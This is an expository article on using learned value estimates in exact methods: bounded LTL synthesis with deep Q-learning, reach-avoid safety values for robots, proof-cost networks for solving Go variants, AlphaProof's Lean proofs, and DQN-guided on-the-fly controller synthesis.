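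Bounded synthesis simplifies the game by avoiding the need to make the automaton deterministic and by turning every LTL formula, including its liveness parts, into a safety game. The size of the game is still a problem. With 20 automaton states and counts from 0 to 4, each state has six possible entries including the blank, so the game has 6²⁰ positions, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. DQS uses a network to estimate values in this game without listing its positions.

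### A Bellman equation for the worst case

Let V(s) be the largest index that the environment can force from position s onwards when the system tries to keep the index low. In each round, the environment makes a move e and the system replies with c. The transition function T gives the next position. Then

V(s) = max( index(s), max over e of min over c of V(T(s, e, c)) )

The worst index from s onwards is the larger of the index of s and the worst index after the next round. Some terms of the Bellman equation for rewards have counterparts here, and the rest disappear.

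| Bellman equation for rewards | Worst-case equation |
|---|---|
| Adds the immediate reward R(s, a) | Uses index(s) as a lower limit on the value |
| Multiplies later value by γ | Has no discount, so a late violation counts in full |
| Averages over the next states | Assumes the environment's most damaging move |
| Takes the action with the largest value | Takes the reply with the smallest value |
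| Allows learning from samples, with unknown probabilities | Requires a known transition function T |

The last row follows from how Camacho and McIlraith define Q-values. Their Q(s, e) is the value of a move by the environment, whereas a Q-value in DQN is the value of an action by the learner. To choose a reply, the program uses T to compute the position after each possible reply and compares the values of those positions. T is known in LTL synthesis because the automaton determines it.

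A game with three positions shows the equation at work. A has index 0. B has index 1, and play always returns from B to A. C is losing and keeps the value 5, the highest that the program records. From A, the environment can make move x, after which the system chooses between A and B, or move y, after which it chooses between B and C. The table starts with each position's index, except for C:

| Round | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
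|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | max(0, min(0, 1), min(1, 5)) = 1 | max(1, 0) = 1 | 5 |
| 2 | max(0, min(1, 1), min(1, 5)) = 1 | max(1, 1) = 1 | 5 |

The values don't change in round 2, so V(A) = V(B) = 1. The system's strategy is to choose the next state with the lowest value. After y, it must go to B, because B has value 1 and C has value 5. After x, it may go to A or B, which have the same value. With either choice, the index never exceeds 1.

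In this game the values also give a proof that the strategy works. If the system always picks the reply with the smallest value, V never rises from one position to the next. No position's index exceeds its V, so the index never exceeds the value of the starting position. The same argument holds for any solution of the equation whose starting value is below the cap, even one that overestimates the true values. For example, V(A) = V(B) = 3 also solves the equation and leads to the same choice after y.

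V(A) = V(B) = 5 also solves the equation, but this solution is useless because B then looks as bad as C, so the system may choose either. The discount rules out such false solutions in the equation for rewards. Camacho and McIlraith state that repeated updates converge, but their proof shows only that an update never increases the largest error, not that the error shrinks. For example, updates never improve a table that starts with V(A) = V(B) = 5. They do reach the true values in a finite game if the table starts with the indexes, since its entries then only rise and cannot pass the true values.

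### How DQS trains its network

The network receives the counts for all automaton states and returns one Q-value for each possible move of the environment. Five input signals give 32 outputs, and each additional signal doubles that number. The program already has T, so it could in principle run the exact updates. Camacho and McIlraith use a network because the exact updates would have to cover the same enormous number of positions as the exact tools do, and because rough values may be enough to find a correct controller.

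Training repeats the following steps:

1. Start at the initial position and simulate both players. Normally, the environment makes the move with the largest Q-value and the system gives the reply with the smallest resulting value. In each episode, each player has a 20% chance of being an explorer, which picks 20% of its moves at random.
2. Store the positions in a prioritized replay memory. End the episode after 50 steps, when the index exceeds K = 4, or when the automaton has no runs left and so nothing can violate the formula any more.
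3. After every four steps, draw 32 positions from the memory and compute a target for every environment move e:

   target = min( K, max( index(s), min over c of max over e′ of round(Q(T(s, e, c), e′)) ) )

4. Adjust the weights to bring the Q-values closer to the targets.
5. At the end of the episode, check the controller that the Q-values define.

The cap K keeps the values of losing positions from growing without limit. Indexes are whole numbers, so the program rounds the network's estimates, which removes errors smaller than one half before they spread to earlier positions. A variant called Double DQS computes the targets with a target network and updates that network after each episode.

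Step 5 checks every position the controller can reach. It starts at the initial position, tries every environment move, applies the system's greedy reply to each, and repeats this from each new position until it finds no more. If all these positions have an index below K, the controller is correct and training can stop. The amount of work depends only on the number of reachable positions.

If the check fails, it returns a losing play, which DQS trains on. Suppose the network in the three-position game wrongly gives C a value of 0. The system then replies to y by moving to C, and the check returns the play from A to C. DQS runs one training step for each position in the play, starting from the end, and adds that position to the usual batch from memory. C's value rises first, so the target for A already reflects the correction. In the opposite order, A's target wouldn't reflect it until a later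 update.

The index may stay the same for many steps, and most targets then contain little information, a problem similar to rare rewards in Atari games. Camacho and McIlraith address it by adding a potential to the index, a fraction that measures how close the index is to rising. A run with the highest count has potential 1/(d + 1), where d is the fewest transitions it needs to reach a rejecting state, and the position gets the largest potential among these runs. Suppose two positions have an index of 1, and such a run is one transition from a rejecting state in the first and three in the second. Their values are 1.5 and 1.25, so the second is better for the system. The program drops the fraction from the network's estimate before adding the next position's potential, so fractions don't accumulate into false visits.

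DQS stops after 1,000 episodes if no controller has passed the check. We cannot tell from this outcome whether the specification is unrealizable, it needs a bound above 4, or the network learned badly.

### What DQS solved

Camacho and McIlraith tested DQS on 19 problems from the lilydemo family, a standard set in the synthesis competition. They ran each configuration 20 times on each problem, or 380 times in total. The networks were very small, with two hidden layers that each had as many units as the automaton had states.

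In many cases, a few dozen episodes were enough to find a correct controller in a game with 2³⁰ positions or more. Potentials helped by far the most. Learning from losing plays also reduced the number of episodes. Target networks made the Q-values more realistic but sped up learning only slightly.

The problems DQS solved had simple solutions even where the games were large, and existing tools were much faster. The experiments compare versions of DQS with one another but not with the same search using an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from learning. Luck could account for some of it on the easiest problems, since DQS had up to 1,000 attempts with an exhaustive check after each. However, the clear differences between configurations suggest that better training signals led to better controllers.

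The controllers were also significantly larger than the smallest known ones. The worst-case value does not penalise size, since a detour through a hundred extra positions does not worsen the value if the index stays low. This is a drawback for circuits, where each additional state takes up hardware.

The method failed mainly on large specifications. Some formulas are too big to translate into a single automaton, so synthesis tools split them into parts and build an automaton for each. On the lilydemo problems, splitting increased the number of network inputs and required somewhat more training. On large specifications, where splitting is necessary, the greedy controllers never passed the check. A controller fails the check if it gives a single bad reply in a reachable position, and a larger game has more positions where this can happen. Camacho and McIlraith suggest using the Q-values to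 guide a more thorough search instead of following them greedily, and later LTL synthesis tools put learned advice inside an exact solver.

### Safety margins for continuous systems

Robots and vehicles have continuous states such as position, heading and speed, and engineers can usually measure how close they are to a failure. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the obstacle. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin over the rest of the run under the best possible control. If V(s) is negative, a collision is unavoidable. The value satisfies

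V(s) = min( g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) )

where s′ is the state after action a. This is the DQS equation with the signs reversed and without an opponent. A version with disturbances also takes the minimum over what the disturbance can do.

Control engineers have long computed such values with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which solves a differential equation on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the method's practical limit at about five continuous state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has about 310 million points for five variables and about 3.8 × 10³⁰ for 18.

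Q-learning could avoid the grid, but the equation has the same flaw as the one for DQS. For a parked robot with a margin of 2, it becomes V = min(2, V), which every value up to 2 satisfies. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, fixed this with a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

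For the parked robot, the only solution is now V = 2. In general, repeated updates converge to a unique solution, as with discounted rewards. In *λ-Reachability* (2026), which extends the method to humanoid robots, γ is the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends at the current step and its score is the current margin.

Fisac and colleagues compared the values learned by Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions to confirm that the equation was correct. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. That is far too many to solve on a grid, so they had no exact solution to compare with at that size.

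Discounting can make a doomed state count as safe, even when the discounted equation is solved exactly. Suppose a car without brakes rolls towards a wall, one cell per step. Its margin is the number of cells left, or −1 at the wall. The crash is certain from every cell, so the true value is −1 everywhere. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values at distances 0 to 4 are −1, −0.8, −0.52, −0.17 and 0.25. The value is positive four cells from the wall, so the car counts as safe there. With γ = 0.99, the error first appears at 14 cells, and no γ below 1 removes it.

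### Reaching a target without a collision

A robot that optimizes only a safety value may never move. Many tasks have the form (¬failure) U target, which requires the robot to reach a target and avoid all failures on the way. The states from which this is possible can differ from the overlap between the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe. The overlap can include a state from which the robot can reach the target only by driving through a wall and can stay safe only by standing still. It can also exclude a state from which the task is possible, such as that of a glider that cannot stay in the air forever but can reach a runway first.

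Hsu and colleagues combine both requirements in one value. Let l(s) be a target margin that is positive inside the target and negative outside. With signs chosen to match the safety equation, their undiscounted equation is

V(s) = min( g(s), max( l(s), max over a of V(s′) ) )

The inner maximum represents the choice between having arrived and continuing. The outer minimum makes a collision on the way count against the run, even if the run ends well. The discounted version multiplies the right-hand side by γ and adds (1 − γ) · min(l(s), g(s)).

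Here discounting gives a conservative result. Suppose a car on an open road rolls towards a charging point where it can stop. Its target margin is 1 at the charger and minus the number of remaining cells elsewhere. At distances of zero to four cells, the discounted values are 1, 0.8, 0.52, 0.17 and −0.25, the same as for the car and the wall but with the signs reversed. The negative value at four cells wrongly classifies the charger as unreachable, because an episode that ends early counts as a failure to arrive. Hsu and colleagues prove in general that, for every γ below 1, the set of states with nonnegative value lies inside the true set of states from which the task is possible. The first set grows as γ rises, and under mild conditions it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

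They also prove that tabular Q-learning converges to these values on a finite grid of states and actions under the usual conditions. Neither theorem covers a neural network's estimates, so they measured how often a network trained with Double DQN was wrong. A false success is a state where the network predicts success but its own policy fails, and a false failure is the reverse.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
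|---|---|---|---|
| Car with fast turning | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with slow turning | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two cars, attacker and defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

An exact solution would have no false successes if the controller followed the best policy. The network's errors are mostly false successes, especially in the larger systems, so the theorem's conservative guarantee doesn't hold for the approximation. The sign of such a network's output is therefore not a reliable safety test.

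The reach-avoid objective was still better than a sum of costs for learning a policy. Hsu and colleagues compared the two on a particle that moves steadily upwards and can only steer left or right. With a sum of costs, the results depended on the size of the collision penalty, and even with a good penalty the particle often passed close to obstacles. When they added two thin obstacles, the sum-based learner failed to steer around them from the central region, whether or not a collision ended the episode. The reach-avoid learner was correct almost everywhere and didn't need a penalty.

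Because the network is unreliable, Hsu and colleagues call it an "untrusted oracle" and test a state by simulating the network's policy from there and observing whether it succeeds. If the simulator is accurate, this removes false successes by construction. With this test, the false-failure rates for the two cars were 4.8% and 2.5%, so the added reliability did not make the test more conservative.

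One simulation is conclusive only if nothing else can influence the run. In the game with two cars, a simulation tests the attacker against a single behaviour of the defender, so Hsu and colleagues also tried 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of defender moves from sampled starting states. In 33% of the states where the attacker had won its simulation, some sequence stopped it. In one case, the defender made an odd turn that led to a rarely visited state, where the network's values were poor. These tests still miss some defender behaviours, because the defender had to keep each steering action for five steps. The check in DQS covers every move of the environment, but it requires a finite game.

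### Goals that a controller can postpone

Worst-case values cause a different problem for liveness. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) illustrates it with a robot that can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at every step and must eventually reach state 1. Without a discount, staying in state 0 and moving to state 1 both have a Q-value of 1, because a robot that stays can still move later. A controller that picks either of these equally good actions may stay in state 0 forever, even though its Q-values are exactly right.

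The greedy controller is provably optimal for "always" formulas over states, because these formulas only require every future step to be safe. For "until" and "eventually" formulas, the method chooses a run that achieves the best value in the fewest steps. A timer counts down to the step at which that run reaches its goal, so the controller can't postpone the goal indefinitely. For goals that must recur, the controller pursues each in turn and then starts again.

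Bounded synthesis solves the same problem by counting rejecting visits. Each step that a client waits adds one, so a controller that keeps postponing the grant eventually exceeds the bound. The discount in reach-avoid Q-learning also breaks the tie between early and late arrivals by making early ones worth more.

So and colleagues also flew a small drone that had to keep visiting two sites, fetch a key before passing any doors, and reach a worksite within 50 steps. They started with a controller that only headed for the worksite and used values to correct its actions. The drone completed the task when they used values for the whole specification, but with values for the safety requirement alone it only avoided obstacles. Their theory assumes that each action has one known outcome and that no opponent interferes, a much easier setting than LTL synthesis.

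*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents a discounted equation with a unique solution that preserves the exact boundary of the reachable set. In numerical experiments, the boundary agreed closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions. The equation addresses the error in the example of the car and the wall, but a network that approximates its solution can still put the boundary in the wrong place.

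For plants that behave randomly, *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value that is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely, then minimizes cost while keeping that probability at or above a required level. Its algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, so a better one may exist.

According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these methods also need many training samples for a good estimate, which makes it hard to guarantee safety when a robot has to learn while operating, with a limited number of attempts.

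Most builders also want a safe controller to perform well. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn a joint value in which the policy's safety value limits how much task reward can count, so a high reward can't make up for a dangerous route. The two values depend on each other, so the learner updates the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly. Rao and colleagues prove convergence for finite systems. In simulated control tasks with neural networks and adversarial disturbances, they report almost no safety violations after training.

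The equation takes the worst case over the disturbance but averages over any other randomness. If an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.99 and to a crash worth −1 otherwise, the average is 0.98, and the action looks safe. A designer who needs safety in every case has to model such crashes as part of the disturbance.

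## Training game-playing networks to find proofs

A network whose values are too unreliable to certify a controller can still guide a program's search for a proof. Board games are convenient for studying this because their rules are a complete and exact model. How much the network helps depends largely on what it learns to predict. AlphaZero's network predicts who will win, which is useful for playing but much less useful for finding proofs.

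### Playing a game and solving it

A program can play a game well by beating the opponents it meets, but to solve the game it must prove who wins under perfect play. It usually does this by producing a strategy with a winning answer to every legal reply, which is a winning strategy in the sense used in synthesis. Finding one can take much longer than finding strong moves. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) note in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* that the checkers program Chinook was said to have reached superhuman strength by 1996. The proof that checkers is a draw, which used Chinook to guide the search, came about ten years later. KataGo has produced large books of strong opening play for 7×7 Go, but they don't solve the game, because nobody has proved that their main lines are optimal and they leave out almost all possible positions.

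A proof that White wins is an AND/OR tree. Positions with White to move are OR nodes, because one winning move is enough, and positions with Black to move are AND nodes, because the proof has to cover all of Black's moves. Every branch must end in a position that is a win for White under the rules.

Suppose White can play in the corner or in the centre, and both moves win. After the corner move, Black has three replies, and White can win at once against each. After the centre move, Black has ten replies, and after White answers any of them, Black has ten replies again before White can win.

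| Positions in the proof | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| After White's move | 1 | 1 |
| After Black's replies | 3 | 10 |
| After White's answers | 3 (all won) | 10 |
| After Black's next replies | – | 100 |
| After White's next answers | – | 100 (all won) |
| Total | 7 | 221 |

One more round with ten replies would bring the centre's total to 2,221. A solver that starts with the centre move will reach the right conclusion, but with about thirty times as much work.

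### Predicting the size of the proof

AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the result of the game, so a perfectly trained one would give the corner and the centre the same value, 1, even though one wins sooner.

The network's estimates are also least accurate in the positions where a solver most needs them. Self-play produces games between two strong players, but a proof must include a reply to every bad move the losing side could make. Wu, Guei and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding two meaningless stones to a Go position made AlphaZero-like networks misjudge it. Such errors can't make a proof wrong, but they can keep the search in the wrong part of the tree for a long time.

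Wu, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaZero-Based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*, kept AlphaZero's training process but changed what the network predicts. Their Proof Cost Network (PCN) estimates the logarithm of the number of positions a solver must examine to finish the proof. In base 10, the estimate would be about 0.8 for the corner move and 2.3 for the centre move. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since real proofs range from a handful of positions to billions. During self-play, the side trying to prove a win prefers moves with low estimates, while its opponent prefers moves with high ones. The program then trains the network on these games.

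Solvers guided by the proof cost network (PCN) solved more problems than solvers guided by ordinary AlphaZero networks on 15×15 Gomoku (five in a row) and 9×9 Killall-Go, a variant of Go in which Black tries to capture every white stone and White wins by keeping one group alive. The later experiments on the 7×7 board start from a PCN, so they don't repeat the comparison between proof cost and win rate.

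The same target works outside games. *Learning proofs for the classification of nilpotent semigroups* (2021) trains networks to predict the logarithm of the size of a proof by cases in algebra, and always splits on the entry with the smallest prediction. If the predictions were exact, this rule would produce the smallest possible proof.

The search should consider the chance of winning as well as proof size, because a move with a very short proof is no use if it probably loses. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) divides the estimated work for each move by its estimated chance of being a win, and tries the move with the lowest result first. If the corner move had only a 2% chance of winning, it would score 7/0.02 = 350. The centre move, with a 99% chance, would score 221/0.99, or about 223, so the search would try it first.

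Randall and colleagues' solver took an average of 2.32 seconds on 600 positions from 6×6 Go. It took 19.70 seconds without the win rates and 19.58 seconds without the proof sizes. The comparison favours the full version, because they chose positions that it could solve within ten seconds. Both estimates still seem to help, even though the win rates came from random games rather than a trained network.

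### Training the network during the search

A PCN trained from the empty board must still evaluate positions unlike any in its training, so Wu, Guei and colleagues continue training it during the proof. They tested this on 7×7 Killall-Go, where Black places two stones on the first move and many Go experts believe White wins.

The solver has a manager, which builds the top of the proof tree, and several hundred workers. When the PCN predicts that a position is easy enough to solve, the manager sends it to a worker, which examines up to 100,000 positions and returns a win, a loss or no result. A separate trainer plays training games from the positions the manager is currently sending out, and about every two minutes it sends an updated PCN to the manager and the workers. The network may forget what it learned about earlier parts of the game, but this does no harm because the manager's tree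 already records those results.

The baseline was the same solver with a fixed PCN. Each version had nine graphics processors, but the fine-tuning version used one of them to run the trainer. Across 16 three-move openings, fine-tuning cut the total number of positions from 62.1 billion to 13.5 billion (21.69% of the baseline) and the total time from 11.8 days to 2.8 days (23.54%). The set leaves out some openings that neither version could solve within a day, so this solver still cannot solve the full game.

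The largest gain was on an opening called JA, where the solving time fell from 39.5 hours to 6.2 hours. At one position in its proof, two white moves both win, but one is harder to prove. The fixed network gave the harder move a probability of 0.416 and the easier one 0.133. The baseline searched 1.48 billion positions on the harder move. The fine-tuned solver also tried that move first, but soon switched to the easier one and proved the win after searching 136 million positions in total.

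On two easy openings, fine-tuning was slightly slower than the baseline because the search ended before the trainer had produced many updates. When only the workers received the updated network, the opening KE took 15.1 hours, compared with 5.2 for the fixed network and 0.9 when the manager received the updates too. Training the network on a particular opening before the search made KE more than eight times faster but nearly doubled the time for another opening, JC. Anyone who adds learned guidance to an exact solver should therefore measure its effect on the problems they want to solve, including the easy ones.

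### Proofs that depend on part of the board

A solver can also save work by tracking which part of the board a proof depends on. A relevance zone is a set of points such that moves outside it cannot change the result. If White has a proof of life in the lower left corner, the solver need not refute Black's moves elsewhere one by one. It can also reuse the proof in any position with the same pattern inside the zone. At an OR node, the zone comes from the winning move the solver found, sometimes enlarged to respect the rules. At an AND node, it is the union of the zones for all the replies that matter.

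Shih et al. (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, combined relevance zones with an AlphaZero network trained to win quickly. Their program solved 68 of 106 problems from a professional's book of life-and-death puzzles, in which one side has to save or capture a group. The best earlier program solved 11. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), a better way of storing the zones raised the number solved by Shih et al.'s program to 83.

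Different winning moves can lead to zones of different sizes, and a smaller zone rules out more replies and matches more positions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, looked for smaller zones in 10,000 positions from the proofs of four Killall-Go openings. After solving a position, their program banned every point outside the current zone, plus one point inside it, and tried to solve the position again. It stopped after five failures in a row. With the best rule for choosing the banned point inside the zone, the average zone shrank from 26.5 of the board's 49 points to 22.8, or 85.95% of its original size.

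In the position with the largest reduction, the solver's original answers to four lines of play each relied on a different part of the board, so the combined zone covered the whole board. The new answers all relied on the lower left corner. Lin and colleagues expect the stored zones to speed up later proofs, but their experiments measure the size of the zones, not the time saved on new openings.

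Reusing stored results is riskier than using a network to guide the search, because a wrongly reused result can make the proof wrong. Under common Go rules, a player may not recreate an earlier board position, so the legal moves depend on the history of the game. The same arrangement of stones can therefore be a win after one history and a loss after another. Before using a stored result, the solver of Randall and colleagues replays it to confirm that it is legal in the current game.

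### AlphaProof

The search for a mathematical proof also forms an AND/OR tree. One successful step is enough at each point, but if that step splits the goal into several subgoals, the prover has to prove them all. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that uses this structure in an AlphaZero-style search to prove theorems written in Lean. Lean is a formal language whose kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs.

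A state in AlphaProof's search consists of the current assumptions and the goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that performs one step of the proof. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so AlphaProof, like a solver with a PCN, favors short proofs.

When a proof splits into subgoals, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, whereas the size of a game proof is a sum over all branches. A split into subgoals that need 3 and 10 tactics counts as 10 and needs 13 tactics in total, while a split into 7 and 7 counts as 7 but needs 14. Training therefore favours splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. The search gives priority to the subgoal that looks hardest, which makes sense because proving the others is no use if that one fails.

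AlphaZero can generate all its training games from one starting position, but a prover needs many different theorems. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Even mistranslated statements were usable as exercises. The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's specialised processor), and the translation used another 100,000.

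During the search, AlphaProof works on one subgoal at a time and fills in the others with a placeholder axiom that can prove any statement. A finished proof must not contain this axiom, so the last step is to check the complete proof in Lean again and confirm that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. With a sound checker like this, errors in the network can waste computation but cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

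For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on the problem itself, much as the Killall-Go solver does. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and a copy of the network learns from its attempts to solve them. The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks: high-school competitions (miniF2F), past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the undergraduate Putnam competition.

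| Average computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the Putnam problems was 5.3%. AlphaProof's success varied widely by subject. With the extra training, it solved 75.7% of the IMO number theory problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

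At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the competition's hardest, after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand. The automatic translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on its first attempt, and the kernel cannot detect when a translation differs from the original problem.

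By November 2026, machine-checked AI proofs had reached one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That month, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a 17-million-line proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The communities compared the proof's statement with the accepted formal version and ran several independent proof checkers. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

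## Learning which part of a plant to explore

A synthesis program, like a game solver, can save work by exploring the right part of the plant first. On-the-fly directed controller synthesis builds the plant one transition at a time and stops once the explored part is enough to determine whether a controller exists. Delgado and colleagues trained a Deep Q-Network to choose the order of exploration, which affects how soon synthesis can stop.

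### A plant made of small machines

The method models each component of a plant as a small automaton whose transitions are labeled with events. An event that several components share happens in all of them at once, and only if each one's current state allows it. Any other event changes only one component. The controller can block controllable events but can only observe uncontrollable ones.

In a technical report, Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues (2016) tested an early version of the method on a production line called the Transfer Line. A reduced version of the line has one machine, one buffer that holds a single piece, and one test unit. The machine loads a piece, works on it and puts it in the buffer. The test unit takes the piece out and either accepts it or returns it to the buffer. The controller determines when the machine loads a piece and when the test unit takes one, but not when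 the machine finishes or how the test turns out. Taking a piece from an empty buffer or putting one into a full buffer is an error. Each of the three components has two states, which gives eight combinations plus an error state, with 20 transitions between them.

The specification marks some states as desirable, such as the one where the line is empty. The controller must be non-blocking, meaning that from every state the plant can reach under the controller, some continuation leads to a marked state. If the model represents errors as dead ends, a non-blocking controller must avoid them, so this requirement also covers safety.

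Non-blocking is weaker than the liveness properties of LTL. If a test unit returned the same piece forever, the line would never empty, but the controller would still meet its specification because acceptance remains possible at every test. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, a documentation page for MTSA, the tool that implements the method, states that a goal need not occur infinitely often as long as it always remains possible for it to do so. A builder who needs a guarantee that the line will empty has to use another kind of specification.

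The method searches for a director, a controller that allows at most one controllable event at a time. In classical control theory, the goal is the most permissive controller, which blocks an event only when necessary. Finding that controller requires exploring the complete state space, as Ciolek and colleagues point out. A director leaves the operator fewer options, but the search for one can stop before the whole space is explored.

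### Verdicts on a partly explored plant

The search begins at the plant's initial state. Its frontier consists of all unexplored transitions that leave a state it has already found. At each step the program expands one frontier transition, which means that it computes the target state from the components and adds the transition to the explored part. It then updates its verdicts using two opposite assumptions:

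- A state is winning if a director exists even when every frontier transition leads to a losing state.
- A state is losing if no director exists even when every frontier transition leads to a winning state.

All other states stay undecided. On the production line, a well-guided search needs five expansions:

| Step | Event | Arrives at | Verdict on the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load (controllable) | Machine working | Undecided |
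| 2 | Finish (uncontrollable) | Piece in buffer | Undecided |
| 3 | Test (controllable) | Piece in test unit | Undecided |
| 4 | Accept (uncontrollable) | Empty line | Undecided |
| 5 | Return (uncontrollable) | Piece in buffer | Winning |

After step 4 the search has found a loop through the marked state. But the test unit might still return the piece, and that event leads to a losing state under the first assumption. In step 5 the search finds that the event leads back into the loop, which completes the director. It loads when the line is empty, tests when the buffer is full, and otherwise waits.

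Suppose the search had loaded a second piece while the first was still in the buffer. The machine may now finish at any moment and put its piece into a full buffer. Once the search has expanded that event, the state is losing, whatever its other transitions lead to. The controller could try to empty the buffer in time, but Ciolek and colleagues assume that the environment, here the machine, can always act first.

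These verdicts are correct in the full plant. If a state is winning, some director wins from it even when every frontier transition leads to a losing state. That director never lets the plant take a frontier transition, so all its runs stay in the explored part. Later expansions don't change those runs, so the director also wins in the full plant.

Suppose a state judged losing had a winning director in the full plant. In the imagined plant where every frontier transition leads to a winning state, that director would work as before inside the explored part. If the plant left that part, it would arrive in a winning state, where another director could take over. A winning director would therefore exist under the second assumption, which contradicts the verdict.

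Neither argument depends on the order of expansion, so the search is sound however it is guided, as guided exact algorithms are in general. It also always ends with an answer, because the plant is finite and the two assumptions make no difference once the frontier is empty. On the production line, a search that expanded the return event last would expand all 20 transitions and find the same answer.

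The proof assumes that the program computes the verdicts as defined. In a University of Buenos Aires thesis, *Agregando información especifica de dominio para escalar la síntesis de controladores*, Turco (2024) mentions that Zanollo and Duran later revised and corrected the original algorithm. A builder who suspects an error should therefore check this code rather than the network that guides it.

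### Guidance designed by hand

Before anyone trained a network for this search, researchers wrote rules to guide it. Ciolek and colleagues estimate the distance to a goal in a simplified plant whose components stay in every state they enter. For example, a machine that starts working counts as both idle and working from then on. All possible events happen at once in each round, and the estimate is the number of rounds before the goal event becomes possible.

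This estimate can be too low but never too high. If event d requires both b and c to happen first, the real distance to d is 3, but the simplified plant performs b and c in the same round, so the estimate is 2. The estimate also takes little computation. Twenty machines with four states each have over a trillion joint states but only 80 individual ones, so the simplified plant stops changing after at most 80 rounds.

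The search expands the most promising controllable event first. For uncontrollable events, it starts with the least promising, because all of them have to turn out well and the search can skip the rest once one fails. AlphaProof orders its subgoals in a similar way.

On a Transfer Line with 670 million states, this search found a controller in 0.22 seconds. Two other synthesis tools, MBP and Supremica, failed to finish within 30 minutes, and a program that built the whole plant ran out of memory. On the largest line, which had about 10²⁷³⁵ states, the search took 29 minutes and returned a controller with 2,503 states. These experiments used a single family of problems with safety and reachability goals, so they show how much time and memory good guidance can save, but not how often a given rule provides such guidance.

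*On-the-fly informed search of non-blocking directed controllers* (2023) extended the approach to non-blocking goals. Its best rule overall, Ready Abstraction, also estimates distances from how the components depend on each other. Delgado and colleagues used it as their baseline.

### The search as a decision process

It is tempting to take the states and actions of the learning problem from the plant. A policy would then choose an event in each state of the plant, which is the controller's job. The search has to choose among all frontier transitions, wherever they are, and it must also expand uncontrollable events such as the return of a piece. Delgado and colleagues therefore treat the synthesis algorithm itself as the environment:

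| Part of the decision process | Meaning in the search |
|---|---|
| State | The sequence of transitions expanded so far |
| Action | Expanding one frontier transition |
| Reward | −1 for every expansion |
| End of an episode | A verdict on the plant's initial state |

There is no discount, so the return is minus the number of expansions. At the start of the production-line search, the frontier contains two transitions. Loading a piece has a Q-value of −5. Testing a piece from the empty buffer has a Q-value of −6, because it leads to the error state and the search still needs the other five expansions. The network thus learns to predict the number of remaining expansions, much as a proof cost network predicts the remaining work in a game, but without taking a logarithm.

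An ordinary DQN has one output per action, which doesn't suit this problem because the frontier changes size at every step, can grow without a fixed limit, and offers each transition only once. Delgado and colleagues instead give the network a description of one transition and have it return one number. The program evaluates every frontier transition and expands the one with the highest value. Experience replay and the target network work as in standard DQN, with a target of −1 plus the best value on the next frontier.

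The network has only one hidden layer of 20 units, and it ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Larger networks did no better in informal tests. Speed matters because the program has to evaluate the whole frontier before each expansion.

### From small instances to large ones

Training requires solving the same problem repeatedly, so a builder can't train on an instance that is too large to solve even once. The policy has to learn on a small instance and then work on larger ones, where the plant has different states and more events. Delgado and colleagues make this possible by describing each transition with a fixed list of yes-or-no features.

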